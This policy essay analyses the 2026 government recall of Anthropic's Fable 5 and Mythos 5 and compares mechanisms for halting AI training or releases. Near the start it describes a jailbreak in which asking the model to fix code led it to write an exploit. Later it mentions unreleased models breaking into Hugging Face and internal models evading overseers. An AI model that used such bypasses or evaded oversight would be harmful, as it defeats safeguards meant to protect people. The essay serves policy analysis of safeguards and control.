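Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, soon found that Fable would identify software vulnerabilities if they asked it to read code and fix the flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the finding that week.

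The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

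At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed in service.

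| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | All customers | Trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide, with added restrictions | Approved US organisations, with talks about readmitting other partners |

The partial return began with a second letter on 26 June. Lutnick had considered the risk that Mythos 5 would reach people who would misuse it and decided that the safeguards were adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The exemption did not cover Fable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was back in service the next day.

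Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

A block rate of 99% would not be enough on its own. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also relies on monitoring, since a customer who keeps trying the same trick is easy to notice.

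### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. It cited a rule about military and intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but did not identify any such use of the two models, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes. Officials and advisers gave differing reasons elsewhere.

David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks considers a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and a loss of trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused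 to fix anything. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported an additional concern, the suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

These reasons call for different remedies. A new classifier can fix a jailbreak, but it cannot take a model back from a foreign group that has already used it. Strengthening the government's defences would take weeks, whatever Anthropic did. The controls ended after Anthropic retrained its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, which suggests that the jailbreak and the loss of trust mattered most. Lutnick wrote in announcing the end of the controls that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

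Kessler gave the fullest official account on record when he testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call from Amazon. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, handles such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied. Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said the law did not require it.

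Anthropic objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, all eight of the other models it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The method scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon technique seems easy to discover, because anyone might think of asking a model to fix some code. By Anthropic's account, though, it gives attackers almost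 nothing beyond what existing tools offer. An official worried about how easy the trick was and an engineer worried about what it achieved could therefore disagree without either misreading the evidence. The added capability should carry the most weight, since a technique that adds none does no extra harm even if everyone knows it.

Many outsiders objected more to the method than to the idea of government control. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, someone who had backed every serious attempt at reviewable oversight of AI called export control the "least answerable" instrument available. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no jailbreak but still thought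 Anthropic should have taken Fable down. In Congress, the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes this and suggests that the order covered foreigners because export law was the only tool immediately available. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that the day after the order, the Chinese competitor Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised that no border could cut off its users. Z.ai cannot have built the model overnight, so the order can at most have influenced the release's timing and marketing.

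### What the order stopped

The episode confirms that a provider can withdraw a hosted model the same day. It also shows that the provider may be unable to cut off only some users. The government had targeted foreigners, but American customers also lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to look for every internal tool that might call one of the models automatically, including tools that switched to the latest model by default.

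The order also went against the usual priorities of a staged release, because the trusted partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access at the same time as the general public. They waited two weeks for the first exemptions. If Anthropic had verified its users' identities in advance, it might have been able to cut off one group and keep serving another, but that would have meant collecting more personal information from everyone.

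Lutnick's order covered the export, transfer and release of two finished models, but it did not stop training. Mayer Brown's detailed description of the order includes no limit on training, and Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension.

Development may still have suffered indirectly. Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the company's best released models, which they might have used in their research. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a rule could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad, and conclude that the ban locked out most of these companies' engineers. That is probably an overstatement, because the rule exempted US citizens and permanent residents, who include many people born abroad. Anthropic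 has not published how many employees the rule affected. The second letter exempted these employees for Mythos 5 after two weeks, so the rule had little time to affect the company's next model.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau had said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest target for export law. But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would have applied only to foreign staff. One customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

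### Dangers inside the company

The main weakness of release controls is that a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so no limit on sales would have stopped them. Someone could also steal the weights of a model that its developer had never released.

Holding back releases can make this problem worse, because the company can keep using its best model for research while outsiders examine older ones. According to Just Security, internal models are already typically more capable and less constrained than public ones. Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases of advanced models for safety reasons is likely to widen the gap. The AI Futures Project's nine-month wait before a company may use a new model for research would tend to narrow it, because the public could get the model first.

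The gap also means that fewer people look for faults. Fable had undergone thousands of hours of testing before Anthropic released it, yet within three days Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards that Anthropic thought worth fixing. A model kept inside a company for a year does not get this kind of scrutiny.

Supporters of release controls can reply that testing does not have to wait for a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, accepts that pre-release evaluations alone may not give governments enough visibility. It would add periodic independent assessments of each leading company, covering its most capable internal models, its security and its progress toward AI that improves itself. Amodei's June proposal would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control,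 and automated research that could make the other three worse. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

This would tell the government more about what was happening inside a company, but not give it the power to act on what it learned. If assessors found that an internal model was evading its overseers, the June proposal would let the government block the model's release but not stop the company's own researchers from using it. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block training and internal use as well. By then, the Hugging Face incident had shown what unreleased models could do. His change of position suggests that the objection is strong. Controlling releases is still a sensible defence against criminals who need a released product to misuse, but a government worried about losing control of AI has to be able to intervene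 before a model is released.

### A power to block, or only to advise

Amodei and OpenAI published their June proposals eight days apart, and both want mandatory testing. They disagree mainly about whether the government should be able to stop a release after a bad test result.

| | Executive order of 2 June | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's June essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers submit models for testing? | No | Yes, the most capable ones, once CAISI has the staff and expertise | Yes, above a compute threshold |
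| Who does the testing? | Federal agencies | CAISI | A government agency or authorised private organisations |
| Can the government block a release because of the results? | No | No | Yes, if the risks are unacceptable |
| Can it reverse a release? | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI would have CAISI recommend changes and leave the decision to the developer, which would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by the law, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

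Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in a commentary with the same title as the blueprint that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. There is also no agreed test for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. Amodei's version needs the same tests, and bad tests would do more damage there because the government could block a product based on the results. Khan adds that government testers might be faster and more independent than the new private industry of assessors that OpenAI imagines, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine.

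The best argument for OpenAI's version is that officials can abuse a power to block. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when Lutnick's letter arrived, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Amodei recognises the danger and would limit the power to his four risks, require evidence from an outside assessor, and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

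June's events weaken OpenAI's argument. The executive order gave nobody the power to block a release, but within ten days the government blocked one anyway, using a law written for other purposes. Companies could therefore still have releases blocked even if an AI law left that power out. A law that specifically granted the power could at least require officials to give their evidence and let a court check it. The European Union has given its regulators a recall power of this kind.

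Companies can cope with a compulsory review before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese developers must pass a security assessment and register with the state before offering a model to the public, and that more than 700 generative models had done so by the end of 2025. The industry continued to advance quickly. The Chinese system also enforces content controls, so it is a poor example for a democracy, but it is evidence that a compulsory review need not stop releases.

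None of these proposals would have settled the June dispute as quickly as the government wanted. Under OpenAI's plan, the Amazon finding might have led to new recommendations, which Anthropic could have declined. Under Amodei's plan, an assessor could have compared Fable with older models, as Anthropic later did, and would probably have found little reason for a recall. But that comparison might take days, and the government had asked for action within 90 minutes. An emergency law would have to let officials suspend a model before the evidence was complete, and specify how long the suspension could last while the evidence remained incomplete.

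## Who could order a halt, on what evidence, and how it would end

In June 2026 a US cabinet secretary cut off users' access to two finished models within hours, but no American law clearly lets an official stop a company from training its next model. Companies, regulators and groups of states could each stop some AI activity in an emergency, but they would act on different evidence, and only some of them could halt development without cutting off users.

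| Who acts | Trigger | What would stop | Do users keep their models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Thresholds it sets itself | Whatever it chooses | Usually |
| Several companies, by agreement | One company's model fails a danger test | Development, release and some use of similar models | Not if their model resembles the one that failed |
| The European Commission | A serious risk from a model sold in the EU | Release and use in the EU | Not after a recall |
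| The US president, under existing emergency laws | A declared emergency, threat of war or defence need | Foreign dealings, communications or the allocation of computing power | Uncertain |
| The US government, under the Sanders and Casar bill | None needed, since the ban would be permanent | Advanced AI development | Depends on how officials read the definitions |
| States that share control of AI chips | One state withholds its permission | Everything running on those chips | No, under the simplest design |

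### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards, so nobody outside the company could order it to stop under these commitments.

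Anthropic's promises have since become more conditional. A 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. If that failed, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one and pause the training of comparable models until its security was sufficient. Customers would have lost the newest model but kept an older one.

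Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy, which it describes as voluntary, in February. The version now in force took effect on 8 July. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

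That is a better argument against a long pause than against a short one, as Anthropic's own six-week delay suggests. OpenAI made a firmer promise to halt development at its "Critical" risk level, but its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI paused only part of its work and began rewriting the rules.

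California's SB 53 now gives such promises some force. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that put a clear promise to pause in its framework could therefore break the law by ignoring it, which gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

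China has a similar voluntary framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Its "yellow lines" call for more oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. In December 2024, seventeen leading Chinese companies made a weaker pledge to test their models before release and throughout their life.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

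Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can reach it. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect the pace of AI progress to double, so that one year brings the gains that would normally take two. In the second case, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

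Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so its filings to investors show how its judgement changed. On 26 October 2026 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future research.

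The threshold is hard to apply because the measurements are too imprecise to show which side of 2 a company is on. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed earlier, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations doubted that this had happened by mid-July. The range of METR's later estimate also included 2.

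A forecast can trigger action earlier but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but was not allowed to publish them.

Meeting the threshold did not start a halt. Zinner lists the measures the company planned to take at that point, none of which stops training or takes a model away from a customer. The company would record all critical AI development work, use AI to watch for insider threats from both people and models, carry out ambitious security research, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish risk reports for outside review.

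Twenty days later, Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models. He did not give the threshold as the reason. Lotz reports that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January.

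Existing customers lost nothing, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence about what a longer halt would cost, but investors evidently did not see a short one as a disaster. The case also shows how much is left to the company. Anthropic decided when it had met the threshold, what to do in response and whether to delay training, and it will decide when to resume. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, but they had no way to enforce one.

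### Companies pausing together

If the main obstacle to a pause is fear of being overtaken, companies could agree in advance to stop together. Alaga and Schuett proposed a way to do this in *Coordinated pausing* (2023).

1. Developers, or outside auditors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
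4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes only after the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Under the scheme, companies would pause development, new releases and the publication of related research, and would also restrict access to similar models already in service. If OpenAI found that Astra could attack well-defended networks, for example, Anthropic and Google might have to restrict models with similar designs or abilities, even if their customers had done nothing wrong. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how similar a model must be. A company could keep more models available by restricting access only to those that failed the same test.

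Alaga and Schuett describe four ways a pause could be arranged: companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start, but also the easiest to ignore. A company might break a contract if it decided that doing so was worth the penalty. Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor may best balance what would work with what companies would accept, since one organisation could apply the same tests to everyone and decide when work could resume.

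An auditor with this power would also come under pressure. Alaga and Schuett warn that if companies used different auditors, a company that was falling behind might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up. A second auditor could repeat the test that the model failed, but the pause should probably start before the new result came back. Waiting a few days for confirmation is reasonable if the model is securely contained, but much riskier if it has already escaped.

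Experts have supported pausing in principle. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Fudan University reports that Anthropic has proposed a mechanism for leading companies to slow down or pause together, and planned to discuss it with officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors. Anthropic acknowledged that a pause by one developer would achieve much less.

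#### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree among themselves to halt development. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products resembles an agreement to limit supply, even if its members sincerely want to prevent a disaster. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it could lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

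On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI endorsed a slower pace of AI development within hours of one another. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

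The subscribers will probably need more than those statements. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that companies that act alike have not necessarily agreed to do so. A company may announce a delay and hope its rivals follow. Privately promising to stop if they do carries more legal risk, but a company that fears being overtaken needs that mutual commitment.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could make a separate agreement with a third party, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. Separate agreements would not guarantee protection from antitrust liability, because courts can find a conspiracy among competitors that deal only through an intermediary. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who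 answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies might be able to coordinate a pause under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements that help provide for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies cooperate on supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic. The government would have to show that an AI pause served national defence, and would have to supervise the agreement. Because this would take time, the companies would need to prepare the agreement before an emergency.

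### Powers that governments already have

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission an explicit power over finished models. The Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a risk. Providers that fail to comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

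Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, so it can now order a recall. It has no general power to halt training, because the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a company in California used a dangerous model only to build its successor, the Commission would have little basis for stopping it. If the company sold that model in Europe, the Commission could order a recall there, but customers elsewhere could keep the model and training could continue.

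The United States has several emergency powers, but Congress wrote none of them to stop AI training.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. This could stop a company from buying foreign chips or serving foreign customers. The law would be harder to apply to an American company training a model on chips it already owns.

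The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In an emergency, a president might use this power to order a data centre to stop training a model and use its chips for security work. The AI company could keep serving customers on its other chips. But nobody has tested this use of the act in court, and many of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under another part of the act that required companies to report large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

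A third law, the Communications Act of 1934, lets the president order "the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a war or threat of war. Whether this covers an AI company's servers is debatable. If it does, an order could do the reverse of what a development halt needs, cutting customers off from a hosted model while the company kept training in a building that needed no outside connection.

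A president who stretched these laws would also risk losing in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A company might comply with an emergency order for a few days while it prepared a challenge, but a halt lasting months would need a firmer legal basis.

### Laws that Congress and California considered

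California came close to requiring AI developers to be able to stop training. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before training began, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions it controlled. The developer would also have had to describe when it would use that ability and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

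The bill's definition of a full shutdown covered both stopping training and disconnecting customers, though an emergency may require only one of them. The bill did not forbid separate switches, but a company with a single switch would have had to disconnect its customers to stop a training run. The bill gave no official a general power to order a shutdown whenever a danger appeared, though the state's attorney general could seek a court order if a developer broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

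In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill, which has not become law, is the most direct proposal for a legal halt in the United States, and companies could not avoid it by keeping a model private.

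The ban's effect on existing users depends on how broadly officials read its precursor traits. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) criticized it in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. If officials read the traits as broadly as that title suggests, people could lose models they already use. Congress could avoid this by listing the released models that may stay in service and allowing developers to repair their safeguards. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. That ban would affect fewer of today's services, but inspectors would have to distinguish routine coding help from AI that builds its own successor.

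Lifland supports Amodei's proposal to let officials block training and internal use as well as releases, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Disputed judgements seem unavoidable either way, but a legal process would at least identify who made the decision and let someone challenge it.

The White House has so far preferred a promise from AI companies, and on 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to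 meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The accord creates no new legal requirement and no trigger for a halt. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee must make sure the company fixes it, but the company does not have to stop training in the meantime. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Karpf had asked less than two weeks earlier whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and the government has decided that, for now, it should.

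### Chips that need several states' permission

A government that halts AI development at its own companies may still fear that another government is secretly continuing. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a new US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline only lets governments warn each other. Shared-key schemes are meant to let each side stop training runs in the other country.

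Each AI chip would contain a secure processor that lets the chip work only while it holds a valid permit, which might last a week. Before the permit expired, each participating state would sign a new one with a secret digital key. The chip would check the signatures and run for another week only if all of them were genuine. If even one state refused to sign, every chip covered by the current permit would stop when it expired.

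Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a state that suspected cheating could stop development everywhere by withholding its key, whereas under an ordinary treaty it would have to persuade others to impose sanctions. Finke hopes governments will build such a system but does not assume they will. Without it, a great power's main reason to comply with an agreement would be to protect its reputation.

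The hardware would have to withstand tampering by the governments it was meant to restrain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone interferes with it. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but warns that most of the verification methods it studied need years of research before they could be used.

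In the simplest design, everyone loses access to their models, because a chip's permit does not depend on what the chip is doing. A hospital's chatbot would stop at the same moment as a secret training run. The states could exempt certain data centres, but each would then have to trust that the others were not training models there.

A better design would use separate permits for different ways of connecting chips. Like the slow cables in the MIRI plan, this would separate serving customers from large training runs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. During a halt, states could withhold permission for fast connections between groups and keep renewing the permits for each group. Most hosted services could then continue, but so could automated research, which also consists largely of running finished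 models. A state worried about that research would still have a reason to withhold every permit.

#### Buterin's worldwide pause

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a version of this idea in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He generally wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, and he distrusts measures that concentrate power. To manage AI risk, he would first make people and companies legally liable for harm. If liability proved too weak, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years, giving humanity time to get ready for more dangerous AI.

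New industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could switch off a rival's machines and keep its own running. Consumer computers would need no permit, so the cut in computing power would fall short of 100%. Buterin accepts this gap because closing it would require controls in people's laptops and heavy pressure on small countries.

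This protects people against some abuses of power, but it would be hard on anyone who relies on a hosted model. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company uses 19 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers. If it lost 90 units and used the remaining 10 for customers, it could provide about half its present service. If it lost 99, it could provide about 5%. These figures overstate the service that would remain under Buterin's design, because the cut would not fall evenly. Every industrial chip with a lock would stop, so a company that relied on such chips could serve nobody, while someone running a small open-weight model on a home computer would be unaffected.

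Buterin's plan is therefore a last resort for dangers from models already in use or from a secret project that nobody can find. If the aim is only to halt new training, it would cut off far more than necessary. Adding separate permits for inference would preserve more services but weaken the all-or-nothing rule that stops one country from favouring itself.

### How a halt would end

A government that starts a halt without saying how it will end gives companies and other governments a reason to resist. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, counting closely linked pairs as one, and found that none specified what had to be achieved for the agreement to end entirely. They mostly set out how a state may leave early.

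Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits the compute used in training, and expects people to keep using models at least as powerful as today's. The limit could rise in steps as the danger fell. Finke judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which means a condition is met only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies try to game it. The second is that the condition preserves each state's sovereignty, including a way out if its view of AI changes. The third is that all sides can agree on whether the condition has been met. The last is precedent, meaning that the condition should preferably have worked in earlier treaties.

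| Condition for easing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
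| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety has the best rating for accuracy, but nobody has agreed on how much progress is enough. Governments could ask experts whether AI had become safe, but might disagree with the answer. They could also require a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours in total attacking a protected model, and none defeated its protections in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A short private test would therefore be poor grounds for ending a halt.

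Leaving existing models in use would provide some evidence about whether companies could manage stronger ones. If existing models kept causing serious incidents, governments would have reason to doubt it. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. But someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A year with few incidents from today's models would also reveal little about models with new abilities, so the medium rating for accuracy seems too high.

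Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for easing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member states could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. Any state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

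The length of the notice period is based on how fast a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. If such a country got enough chips to train a model at the compute limit and began construction, a member that wanted to stay ahead would give notice immediately but remain bound until the period ended. Finke assumes that the outsider's training run would need about as much computing power as one large American data centre contributes to a frontier run today. The fastest gigawatt-scale project now planned would take 12 months, but one developer has built a frontier data centre in about four. If the notice period were longer than four months, the outsider might start training while the member was still bound.

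Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites, but it may still be too long for an agreement with a low compute limit. By the MIRI plan's figures, 10,000 H100 chips could reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. An outsider could put the chips in an existing building, so members would have to rely on controlling chip sales rather than on the time construction takes.

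If efficiency grew sixfold a year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 10²⁴ after about two and a half years. A fixed ban above 10²⁴ would therefore stop blocking that model about halfway through a five-year agreement, so the members would need to lower the limit during that time. If the limit had a final date, companies would also save up ideas and hardware for the day it ended. Raising the limit gradually would reduce the sudden jump that followed.

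### False alarms and triggers that fire too late

Any rule for starting a halt has to trade unnecessary stops against missed dangers. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose three states hold keys to the same chips and each judges independently when to withhold its key. Each has a 5% chance in a given year of withholding it for a bad reason, such as a mistaken warning or an attempt at blackmail. If a real danger appears, each has a 60% chance of recognising it and acting.

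| | Any one state can stop the chips | Two states must agree to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unjustified stop each year | 14% | 0.7% |
| Chance of stopping a real danger | 94% | 65% |

The better rule depends on what the keys control. If withholding a key cuts off the models that hospitals and power companies use, as well as halting training, a 14% chance of an unjustified stop is unacceptable. If withholding a key only delays new models for a few weeks, governments might accept that risk to avoid missing a third of the real dangers. Keeping existing models available therefore makes it easier to justify acting on incomplete evidence.

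A short halt over a false alarm need not do much harm. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would set progress back by only a few days, though such a delay would also add little safety if the alarm were real. Stopping all capability research would set progress back further and add more safety.

The harm from abuse is harder to estimate. An official could halt one company's training to punish it or help its competitor, and customers might never notice because the existing service would keep working. Requiring similar treatment of companies with similar models would make such abuse harder, as would giving a court the evidence within days, even if the judge had to see it in private for security reasons. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a set procedure and not depend on "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

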